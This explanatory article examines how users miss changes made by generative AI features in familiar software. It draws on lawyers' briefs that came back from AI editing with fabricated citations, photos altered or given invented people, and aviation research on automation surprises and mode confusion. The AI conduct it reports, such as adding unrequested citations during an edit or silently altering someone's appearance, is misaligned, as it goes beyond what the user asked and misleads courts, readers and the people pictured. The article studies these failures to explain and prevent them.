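# How users of familiar software can see what a generative AI feature changed

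## What happens when an editing tool starts to generate?

A generative feature uses an AI model to produce new text, pixels, speech transcripts, formulas or code, including when the user asked only for an edit. Word processors, photo apps, spreadsheets and code editors now contain many of these features. Software makers often put them behind commands that resemble the old ones for fixing a spelling mistake or straightening a picture, so a user who expects a correction may get new material instead. Some platforms also alter users' photos without being asked, as Foley reported in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people out* (2026). Because generated material usually reads or looks like the rest of the work, people can pass on an invented citation, an altered face or a changed figure without knowing it is there.

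In October 2025, David Bernstein, a senior associate at the law firm Buchalter, was preparing a brief seeking legal fees for his client in an Oregon trademark dispute. Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025) reports that he did his research in Westlaw, a legal database, and wrote a draft. He then copied sections of it into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and told it to improve the writing, a job the firm described as "wordsmithing". He pasted the revised passages into the brief without reviewing them, and the version he filed contained two false citations that Copilot had added.

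The judge, Michael Simon, caught the error and examined both citations in *Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Interim Attorney's Fees*. *Stell v. Cardenas* does not exist in any court. Its docket number belongs to a real lawsuit that Simon had presided over, which closed 17 days before the supposed decision. He called *Page v. Parsons* "almost real". A 2012 Oregon appeals decision of that name does concern the right statute, but the brief presented it as a 2017 federal ruling, and the volume and page number lead to a death-penalty case from Missouri. The real *Page* does not address when a court should award fees. Bernstein learned of the citations from the judge's order. The firm apologised and offered remedies, including more training and a $5,000 donation. Two days later, in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, Simon (2025) accepted them and imposed no formal sanctions.

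In a sworn declaration, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025), Bernstein wrote that he had turned to Copilot for its "editing functions," to fix grammar and spelling and improve badly phrased sentences. He added, according to Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations*, that he had not meant to use it for research or drafting. A user's working belief about what a system does and how it will respond is called a mental model. Bernstein's was that Copilot would work on his wording and leave his legal authorities alone, which would have been true of a spelling checker.

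Two more terms help describe what went wrong. The scope of a change is everything in the user's document, picture or file that an action altered, added or removed. Here it included the rewording Bernstein wanted and two court cases he didn't want. The court cases were an unrequested change, meaning a change outside what the user's command asked for, whether or not it is an improvement. If Copilot had added two real and relevant cases, the brief would have been better, but Bernstein would still have signed a legal argument containing authorities he had not chosen and did not know about.

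It can be unclear what a request covers. A colleague asked to "improve the writing" might take that to include supplying a missing citation, but one would expect the colleague to mention it.

### Correcting and generating

A traditional spelling checker compares each word in a document with a stored list. If a word is not on the list, the program underlines it and suggests some near matches. When the user accepts one, the program replaces only that word. Autocorrect makes the replacement without asking, but it also changes one word at a time. Older photo commands are just as limited in what they can introduce. A brightness slider recalculates the values of pixels that the camera recorded, and a crop removes the edges, so either can spoil a picture but neither can add a person to it.

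A language model that "improves" a paragraph typically goes through these steps:

1. The software joins the user's instruction and the pasted paragraph into one input and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, how probable it is as the next one.
3. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, and adds it to the end.
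4. The model repeats the calculation with the longer text, and so on, until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer.
5. The software shows the finished answer or puts it where the old paragraph was.

The model generates the whole improved paragraph token by token, including the sentences that look untouched. It usually copies those sentences exactly, because the original text is in its input and makes the same wording very probable. But no step in this procedure prevents a name, a number or a citation from changing, and no step checks whether a new one is correct. Simon quoted another federal court's summary of this point, that chatbots are "designed to mimic patterns of words, probabilistically".

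Bernstein's brief is a plausible example of an edit turning into an invention. It argued that federal courts had "consistently held" a certain view about the timing of fees. In legal writing, a citation nearly always follows a sentence like that, so a model continuing the text would give a high probability to text that looks like a citation, whether or not a suitable case exists. This is an inference, because nobody has published a record of what Copilot computed or of exactly how the sentence read before the edit. Suitable cases seem to have been scarce. Simon noted that the client had not cited one real case in which a federal court advanced fees in similar circumstances, though Buchalter later pointed to a 2009 Oregon decision.

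Some tools regenerate the whole text, but a developer can instead have the model return only a list of replacements, which ordinary code then applies to the file. The rest of the file stays as it was. Buttons with the same label in two programs can use these different methods, and the user usually can't tell from the label which one a program uses.

Image models can redraw a photo in much the same way that language models rewrite text. Many of them compress the photo into a set of numbers, generate a new set that fits both the old one and the user's instruction, and expand the result into pixels. This process redraws the whole picture, so a face in the corner comes out as a new face that resembles the old one. Small details such as skin texture are especially likely to change, because the compression loses some of them and the model fills the gap with something typical. If the user has marked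 an area to edit, the software can paste the original pixels back everywhere else. If the user only typed an instruction, there may be no marked area, and the software may keep the whole redrawn picture.

In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, magazine writer Smith (2026) describes asking for a dog. The AI also edited her face, as if to improve her looks, so the scope of the change was wider than her request.

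### Cases from other software

The best-documented case besides Bernstein's is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment dispute that reached the California Court of Appeal. In its September 2025 opinion, reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), the court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the decisions exist, but the quoted words do not appear in them. For example, the brief attributes a quotation about the purpose of a rule on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to a decision that never mentions summary judgment.

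The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the judges that he had written first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the enhanced briefs through other AI platforms to check for errors. Whatever those programs showed him, he did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them, and the second round of AI did not prevent the problem. The judges observed that the other side seemed to have become aware of it only when the court raised it. They fined Mostafavi $10,000, which they described as a conservative sum because he had shown remorse and had not meant to deceive anyone.

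This was less clearly an edit gone wrong than Bernstein's case. In his written response, Mostafavi acknowledged that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds like a request for authorities. At the hearing, he spoke of enhancing a draft. Both can be true, since a person can ask for several things while writing a long brief. In that case, some of the new quotations were bad answers to a request and others may have been unrequested changes, but the opinion does not distinguish between them.

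An Alabama case shows a different mistaken belief. In *United States v. McGee*, summarised in Ropes & Gray's tracker of court orders on AI, a court-appointed defence lawyer filed a motion to postpone a trial. The motion cited cases that did not exist and attached quotations to the wrong sources. He had used Ghostwriter Legal for research, so he wanted new material from it, but he was mistaken about where that material came from. He considered the service a "reliable research program", even though he knew that ChatGPT and similar tools could make things up. He did not apply that knowledge to a product with a more professional name. The problem came out in court, where the judge ordered him to explain himself and the defendant said he had lost confidence in his lawyer.

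The judge, Terry Moorer, fined the lawyer $5,000 and told him to file a copy of the order in his other cases for the next 12 months. Moorer said he went beyond a fine because false citations keep appearing even though the legal profession generally knows that AI can invent cases, according to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*.

With pictures, the person who gives the command may not be the one who can see what went wrong. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (October 2026) told how she came across a photo of herself in a workplace newsletter. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange images, not to change how anybody looked, but the printed picture showed her with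 smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. A colleague laying out the page may have seen nothing wrong with the photo, but Morgan noticed the change because it was her own body.

The cause is still uncertain. Canva, the design company that responded to the complaint, said that its software does not automatically retouch photos and that it was looking into the case. Around the same time, BBC Wales ran tests that Tech Times UK describes alongside Morgan's story. Reporters gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and told the tools to make the person "normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at first did so, while Claude and Meta AI refused. These tests do not explain Morgan's case, because the reporters asked for a changed appearance and, by all accounts, whoever made the newsletter did not.

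The last case comes from Apple's photo app. Spatial Reframing, which arrived on iPhones with iOS 27 in September 2026, lets a user adjust the angle of a picture after taking it. Changing the angle exposes areas that the phone has no record of, because they lay outside its view or behind an object. Torres (2026), in *Apple's Spatial Reframing*, explains that the feature fills these areas with generative AI. Dedezade (2026), in *What is Apple Spatial Reframing*, introduced the feature as a way to move the camera afterwards. That description is natural, but it encourages users to think the app is revealing more of the original scene.

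One user changed the angle of a horse photo and found an unknown man in the new version. According to TechRadar's *iOS 27's new Spatial Reframing tool puts 'random dude' into Redditor's photo*, the original showed a tiny bit of a hat. Presumably the model added a man because a hat usually has someone wearing it. The user noticed him at once and posted the result on Reddit.

The user asked for a new angle, which is impossible without inventing some pixels. A bit more grass or fence would fall within that request. The stranger's face seems to fall outside it, although the same process produced both. Whether a change is unrequested depends on what the command asked for, and with commands like this one, users may not clearly know what they have asked for until they see the result.

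The cases also differ in how much a person must know to spot the change. Anybody who took the horse photo knows that no such man was in it. Morgan's picture looks wrong only to somebody who knows her. A false citation has the right form, so a reader has to look up the case to catch it. According to Buchalter, Bernstein's supervising colleague did not check the cases in the brief because Bernstein's earlier work had been good and Bernstein had not mentioned using AI. The colleague also had the wrong mental model, since he thought he was reading Bernstein's own work.

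### What such cases can show

Cases like these show that false material from a generative feature has ended up in finished work, even though the people handling it had strong reasons to be careful. Most of the evidence about why this happened comes from the people who were in trouble for it.

Bernstein's account was part of Buchalter's plea for leniency. The firm argued that courts had mostly sanctioned lawyers who used AI for research, and that Bernstein deserved milder treatment because he had used it only to edit. It cited two similar cases. In *Dastou v. Holmes*, in Massachusetts, a lawyer had wanted ChatGPT to check spelling, grammar and formatting and was unaware that it had altered her filings beyond that. In *Vita Law Offices v. Lockridge Grindal Nauen*, in Florida, a lawyer using Copilot only for editing ended up with false quotations. Three lawyers in three states gave courts similar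 accounts, which is some evidence that the accounts are true. However, the firm chose the comparisons to support its own request, and it is more comfortable for a lawyer to tell a judge that they used AI to fix grammar than to find cases.

Another filing shows how hard it is to check such a story. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a Washington lawyer who had put a brief through the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid and was "unaware quotes had been added". But in the same explanation, the lawyer admitted to taking quotations and cases from an AI product of the legal publisher Lexis without double-checking them. The errors could therefore have come from the research tool, an editing tool or both. National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) describes what appears to be the same case. It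 reports that all nine citations were wrong and that the judge, Amit Mehta, called the conduct reckless and imposed sanctions.

In 2024 the Australian network Nine aired an altered image of the politician Georgie Purcell that replaced her dress with other clothing. Nine apologised and, according to researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre, attributed the edit to an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. As with the lawyers, this explanation came from the party being held responsible.

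Courts don't need to determine the cause, because they hold the lawyer responsible either way. The judges in *Noland* accepted Mostafavi's word that he had not known about fabricated authorities and fined him anyway, since a lawyer has a basic duty to read what he cites. Cause still matters to someone designing or choosing software. Bernstein was at fault for not reading the revised passages, but he also misunderstood what the tool might do to them. A rule about reading addresses the fault but does little to correct the misunderstanding, which the next user may share.

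These examples don't show how often AI tools go beyond their instructions. 404 Media drew its examples from a database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains, which in September 2025 held more than 410 court cases worldwide, 269 of them in the United States. It includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem, and no one knows how many briefs lawyers put through an AI tool in the same period or how many came back with nothing wrong. Errors are probably also more likely to be caught in court filings than elsewhere, because an opponent and a judge can look up every citation, while few people compare an office newsletter with the original photographs. Estimating the rate takes controlled tests, in which researchers know exactly what they asked for and can compare the output with the original.

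## What did studies of pilots find about losing track of automation?

David Bernstein learned from the judge's order what Copilot had added to his brief. Researchers call this an automation surprise, when an operator discovers that an automated system has done something unexpected. Most research on these surprises concerns airline pilots, and how far it applies to generative software is a separate question. The research began with simpler machines, such as word processors.

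A mode is a state of a system that changes what an input does. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, and presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because muting works only in the television mode. The remote doesn't display its mode, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last. Pressing "mute" here is a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode.

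The psychologist Donald Norman wrote about mode errors in the early 1980s and thought that better feedback would prevent many of them. In his 1983 guidelines, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, he recommended making a system's state clearly available to the user. Some text editors of that period were obvious candidates for such feedback because the same keys typed letters in one mode and gave commands, such as moving the cursor, in another.

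Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested two kinds of feedback on a text editing task. In four conditions, participants changed mode with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, and with or without a visual sign of the current mode. The researchers counted an error whenever someone tried to move around the text in typing mode or type in command mode. Both the pedal and the visual sign reduced errors, but the pedal worked better, probably because people can feel a pedal under their foot without having to look for it.

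An editor like this changes mode only when the user tells it to, but an airliner's autopilot can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or when the pilot's settings would make the flight unsafe. The pilot therefore needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do in that mode. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University pointed out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that a pilot can now go wrong without touching anything, by failing to step in when the automation does something unwanted.

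### What pilots could not predict

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The pilot can enter the whole route on a keyboard or use a separate panel to set one target at a time, such as an altitude or a heading. There were at least five ways, or modes, for changing altitude alone. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites a 2004 Boeing report that put the total on a typical airliner at about 25 modes.

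The two researchers first sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had experiences to report may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are a weak guide to pilots in general.

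Sarter and Woods collected 28 reports of modes that changed without a command from the pilot. Other pilots had changed the cruising speed and assumed that the new speed would carry over to the descent. It didn't, so the aircraft sped up when they expected it to slow down. Another 54 reports described entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at the time, which required different formats.

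Sarter then watched 10 crews learn to fly the aircraft over 15 training sessions. They learned the routine steps quickly, but late in the course many still had trouble when a situation was new or complicated. Some could correctly describe what the automation does in a normal takeoff but couldn't apply this knowledge to a takeoff that went wrong.

An experiment then tested pilots on problems drawn from the reports and observations. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown with this kind of cockpit, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

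Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, moves the throttle levers to takeoff power and keeps driving them there until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting it, and only three of those remembered it when asked directly. Of the four who got it right, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

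The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three methods that work, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, so in a real emergency they could waste time on the wrong button.

During the final descent, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markers disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The researchers had not set out to time this, so the figure is rough.

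Pilots also had trouble anticipating what the automation would do. Only five could name both important mode indications that should appear during the takeoff run, and only five knew the altitude at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available.

Experience made a clear difference in only three of the main tasks. But it seemed to help pilots avoid the common mistake of entering a new target and then forgetting to switch on the mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

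The experiment shows that pilots can have such gaps even after long experience flying the aircraft. One comment from the discussions afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." However, many of these results come from answers to questions, and pilots might act differently when flying. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. The experiment therefore can't show how often such gaps cause trouble in the air.

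### Whether pilots look at the mode display

Airliners show the active modes as a row of abbreviations on the main flight display. Pilots who lose track of the mode might not look at this row, or might look at it without understanding it. A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, which included Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, used eye tracking to find out which.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew for an hour in a simulator, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while equipment recorded where they looked. At three points, the experimenters artificially changed a mode indication to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

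The results, published in 2007, supported both explanations. Pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had come on, and they often missed automatic changes. At other times they saw the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman later stressed in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot may look at an indication without understanding it, or know something without having looked at it.

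Rosenkrans reports a similar result from Boeing's research, in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes even though the display drew a green box around a mode indication for a short time after it changed. Rosenkrans also describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced every change normally, but 11 of 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended path.

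Pilots reasonably watch speed and altitude closely, since those keep the aircraft safe, but this means they tend to discover a problem late. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that crews mostly notice a misunderstanding of the automation when the aircraft does something odd, which may leave little time to recover. Rosenkrans retells a harmless case from 2007, in which a DC-9 first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of the mode that holds altitude. Light turbulence hid the slow climb that followed, and the crew found out when an alarm went off 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

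### Why pilots lose track

An incident from a NASA simulator study shows how several causes can combine within a few seconds. Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, drawing on an earlier report by NASA researcher Everett Palmer.

Air traffic control had told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the target. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to make the aircraft hold a set airspeed as it climbed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly at its target altitude. This disarmed the capture, because the new mode would now stop the climb. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster, which took the autopilot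 out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing set to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its target he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet, with a warning sounding.

The trouble began when a mode changed without a command. The captain turned the wheel, which was the right action for the mode he believed was active. He could not have read a new indication in a tenth of a second, so even a very attentive pilot could have made this error.

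Another problem was that one input had effects in several places. A moment earlier, turning the wheel would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed, but after the mode change it also cancelled the stop at 5,000 feet. Sarter and Woods describe a similar trap in the fatal crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target when the pilot selected a lower altitude, the selection also switched on a mode that let the engines idle and ignored the altitude limits programmed into the computer. The crew realised what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

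Weak feedback then made the change hard to notice. The captain had perhaps 15 seconds to notice it before the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and the main clue was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed inadequate feedback like this for many of the problems people attributed to automation itself.

Poor feedback can make people lose track of automation even when they understand how it works. Degani once set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then used the accelerator to drive at 60 for about 10 miles and forgot that the system was on. When he lifted his foot on an exit ramp, the car slowed to just under 40 and then lurched forward into the intersection, which was empty. Andre and Degani show that the controls looked the same whether the cruise control had a stored speed to return to or had never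 received one, so even a driver who understood the system completely would have had to remember which was true.

The captain's remark also shows a gap in his mental model. He believed that an armed capture stays on until the aircraft reaches its target, but the autopilot had disarmed the capture after it armed. His belief would have matched what happened on any flight where he left the controls alone during those few seconds. Normal use rarely exposes a gap like this. Sarter and Woods add that pilots tend to stick to a few familiar methods, so they avoid the features they understand least and have few chances to discover what they have misunderstood.

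In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain surprises in which the automation had worked properly, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. In one scenario, which closely resembled the captain's climb, air traffic control changes the altitude just as the autopilot begins to level off, the pilot enters the new figure, and the aircraft keeps climbing. Of the pilots who received that question, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave none. The share giving only acceptable explanations was 83% for the simplest scenario, where a pilot flying by hand would meet the same difficulty, and 21% for one that depended on hidden calculations in the flight computer.

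Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores. Pilots with more experience of automation did slightly worse, though that could be due to chance. These results suggest that time in the cockpit alone won't fill the gaps.

Woods and Sarter judged that automation is most likely to surprise users when it acts without an immediate command, its feedback is weak, and the user's mental model has gaps, all of which were true of the captain's climb.

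### Searching for surprises with a program

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wanted to find such traps before pilots ran into them. Simulator flights can cover only a small share of the possible combinations of events. His method instead uses model checking, in which a program works through every situation that a simplified description of a system allows. The analyst must describe both the machine and the pilot's mental model as finite state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them.

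For the captain's climb, the method goes as follows:

1. The analyst describes the autopilot. Rushby needed only its current mode, which could be one of four, and whether the capture was armed. He left out speeds and exact altitudes.
2. The analyst describes a plausible mental model. Here it has one item, whether the pilot thinks the capture is on. Pressing the capture button turns it on or off, and reaching the target altitude turns it off.
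3. The analyst defines agreement. The pilot should think the capture is on exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is in the levelling-off mode, since the aircraft will stop at its target in either case.
4. The program applies the rules in every possible order, starting from the initial state. After each event it checks for agreement, and if it finds a mismatch it prints the events that led there.
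5. The analyst changes the machine, its display or the pilot's instructions and runs the search again.

Four modes and two yes-or-no items make at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, so the program can check all those it can reach. In 0.24 seconds, on a computer from the 1990s, it found the sequence that had caught the captain:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Pilot thinks capture is on? | Agreement? |
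|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The search also helped check repairs. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had examined the same problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude for a while, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, but the pilot would expect it to stay armed. After he fixed that, the program found that pressing the capture button again during levelling off caused another mismatch, because it disarmed the capture without stopping the manoeuvre. After a third repair, the two descriptions agreed in every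 state.

He then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time, and this produced many mismatches. Next, he gave the autopilot a light showing whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before touching anything. With these changes, mismatches no longer occurred after any of the pilot's actions. This version didn't account for the chance that a real pilot might also forget to check the light.

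The method finds sequences in which a machine breaks a reasonable expectation, including rare ones that nobody would think to test. It cannot show that a cockpit is free of surprises, because the analyst has to guess the pilot's mental model, usually from training materials or expert advice, and a pilot with different beliefs could still be surprised. It also doesn't account for a pilot who is overloaded or fails to recall what they know. Because the description leaves out much of the physical world, some of the sequences the method finds may be impossible in flight.

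Rushby's example was tiny, and he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. He pointed out that engineers routinely search tens of millions of states when checking computer hardware, so size need not be an obstacle. Researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins later applied related methods to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. According to Rosenkrans, even a partial analysis revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect and unintended side effects. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the exhaustive search with simulation.

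### Remedies in the cockpit

The remedy with the clearest figures is making the mode display more noticeable, and the figures are not very encouraging. Pilots missed 30–40% of changes even with Boeing's green box. They may have missed more without it, but Rosenkrans gives no figures for that comparison. In 2006, the United States updated its rules for flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964. The accompanying advice recommended a box or flashing for about 10 seconds when a waiting mode becomes active. It also suggested sounds for some situations, such as when the autopilot is nearing the limits of what it can correct. Unlike a box, a sound can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere.

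Airlines and safety organisations also advised pilots to scan the mode indications deliberately, call out every change and check each new altitude on two displays. These procedures cost little and need no new equipment, but they depend on the kind of looking that pilots in the eye-tracking study often failed to do. Sarter and Woods considered a stricter rule requiring everyone in the cockpit to agree to an input before it took effect, but doubted that it made sense, since automation is supposed to reduce the crew's work. They also suggested a display of what the automation had recently done and would probably do next, but did not test one.

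Mauro and colleagues recommended teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when the aircraft reaches or misses that target. In 2000, Boeing was already preparing materials to explain why and when to use each mode, because courses concentrated on how to use them. Neither Mumaw's account of that programme nor the study by Mauro and colleagues includes a trial showing that pilots trained this way are surprised less often.

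Boeing also worked on a design that would remove much of the problem. It had only seven modes and displayed what the aircraft was doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would no longer have to memorise separate rules for each mode. Boeing presented it as a system for future aircraft, and Rosenkrans gives no results from pilots using it.

He does quote a joint government and industry group, which reported that design, training and use had improved greatly over the previous decade but that crews still had difficulty with the automation. Eleven years later, *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) still cited accidents and incidents involving mode confusion as a reason to develop simpler mode displays.

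## How do users come to misjudge what a generative feature did?

Pilots who misjudged the automation were often relying on a rule that had worked on earlier flights. People who use a generative feature tend to start with such a rule too. They learned it from older software, in which a correction changes the thing it corrects and nothing else. A wrong belief about what the new feature did can then form in four steps:

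1. The user expects the new command to behave like the old one. Someone who has used a spelling checker for twenty years expects a writing aid to work on spelling and phrasing.
2. The command's name and position support this expectation. "Improve writing" sounds modest, and the button may sit in the same toolbar as the spelling checker.
3. The result reads well even where it is wrong, so the user has no reason to look twice.
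4. The new version replaces the old one as plain text. Unless the program marks its changes, the user can't see which parts the model copied and which it made up.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, some of them small, and it is better for some steps than for others.

### One button, two descriptions

Rushby's method for autopilots, which compares a machine with its operator's beliefs after every event, can show where the user goes wrong. For example, someone might use an imaginary "Improve writing" button on a paragraph that ends with a citation. The paragraph can be described by its wording and its facts, which here include names, figures and citations. The wording is either original or altered, and so are the facts.

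In the user's mental model, a click alters the wording and leaves the facts as they were. In the actual tool, a click alters the wording and may alter the facts as well. The two descriptions agree as long as the document contains the facts that the user thinks it contains. One possible sequence is:

| Event | Wording | Facts in the document | Facts in the user's belief | On the screen | Agreement? |
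|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Original | Original | Rough paragraph with a citation | Yes |
| First click | Altered | Original | Original | Smooth paragraph with a citation | Yes |
| Second click | Altered | Altered | Original | Smooth paragraph with a citation | No |
| Third click | Altered | Altered | Original | Smooth paragraph with a citation | No |

The first click does no harm, which seems to confirm the user's belief. The user clicks again, perhaps to get a shorter version, and this time the model replaces a real citation with a false one. A user reading for style won't notice the change. A third click probably won't restore the real citation, because the model now receives the false one in its input and is likely to copy it. Undoing the last two clicks would restore it, but the user has no reason to do that.

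The mismatch could also have come on the first click, or never. Suppose, for illustration, that one click in 50 alters a fact. After 20 clicks, about 67% of users (0.98^20) would have had no facts altered and would reasonably conclude that the button leaves facts alone. After 100 clicks, about 87% would have had at least one fact altered, though they might not know it.

A developer could remove the mismatch by changing the program, for instance to lock citations or flag new ones. The user's belief could also change. A user who knows that any click can alter the facts would have a reason to check them each time.

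### Expectations from other tools

David Bernstein's own account is the only evidence of what he expected from Copilot. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a workshop proposal called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give a clearer, though hypothetical, example of a habit that could fail in a new tool. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list the files that Git, a program for tracking versions of code, should leave out. A programmer might assume that an AI coding agent, which carries out tasks in several steps and can change files by itself, also stays away from the listed files. If it doesn't, the programmer may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

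Real students made a comparable mistake in a graduate data science course at an American university. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) studied 36 students in the course, whose backgrounds ranged from computer science to music. The students analysed data in Google Colab, an online notebook for writing and running short pieces of code. Google's AI model Gemini is built into Colab as a chat panel and as a code generator inside the notebook.

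In a 90-minute demonstration, the instructor explained that the code generator had access to the whole notebook, but the chat panel did not have access to the results of running the code. The instructor also showed how Gemini failed when it wasn't given the necessary details. Many students still assumed that it had access to their data table and its column names. One wrote afterwards, "I thought it already has taken the input that is there on the screen."

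Gemini did not have access to the column names, so it used invented ones, and the code stopped with an error. One novice told it not to use columns that didn't exist, got the same error again, and remarked that Perplexity, another AI product, could do this. The student failed more than five times before reconsidering what Gemini had access to. A more experienced student with the same kind of error printed the first rows of the table, found that the column was called "#total_players", and corrected the code.

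These students based their expectations on other AI products, not on older software. They overestimated what the tool could see, whereas Bernstein underestimated what it might change. Ma and colleagues don't report how many students believed this, but those who did kept believing it after a direct explanation and repeated error messages, and a user whose citation has changed gets no error message.

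Another student wrongly thought that Gemini had to regenerate a whole result to revise part of it, and complained that "sometimes, parts that were correct before end up wrong." The student could have asked for a change to one part of the code, but the demonstration hadn't covered that.

### What the button suggests

Many generative commands are designed to stand out. *Imposing AI*, a 2025 analysis of popular interfaces, found that AI features often get the best positions in toolbars and menus, along with bright colours or moving icons. In the note-taking program Notion, they took up nearly a third of the toolbar. *Imposing AI* attributes this prominence to an effort to get people to use the features. Users can easily notice such a button without knowing what it will do.

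The usual sign for an AI feature is a small sparkle. Cloudscape (2024), a set of design guidelines from Amazon's cloud business, calls it the established symbol for features that use generative AI. *All That Sparkles Is AI*, by Pozos and Schmidt, reports on several Google studies of the sparkle with 2,000 participants from eight countries. It found that people recognised the symbol as a sign of AI, and that one sparkle was enough. But they did not always know what pressing it would produce, such as new text, an analysis or suggestions for editing a picture. In a test on Google's travel pages, they were also unsure whether the AI had generated the material or only analysed existing data.

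Pozos and Schmidt work for Google and give no percentages, so it's hard to tell how common the confusion was. Their history of the icon suggests one reason for the confusion. Google used a sparkle in 2016 for a feature that helped people find documents, and in 2020 for suggested photo edits. It didn't standardise the icon and spread it across its products until 2023, when generative AI took off. A long-standing user could have learned the symbol from features that wrote nothing new.

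Participants in a study by the usability firm Nielsen Norman Group agreed even less about what the sparkles icon meant. They thought it stood for something a little special, but their ideas of what that was varied "widely and wildly", according to a passage quoted in The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon*. The symbol can also mean something unrelated to AI, such as a paid membership on the publishing site Medium, according to Fast Company Middle East.

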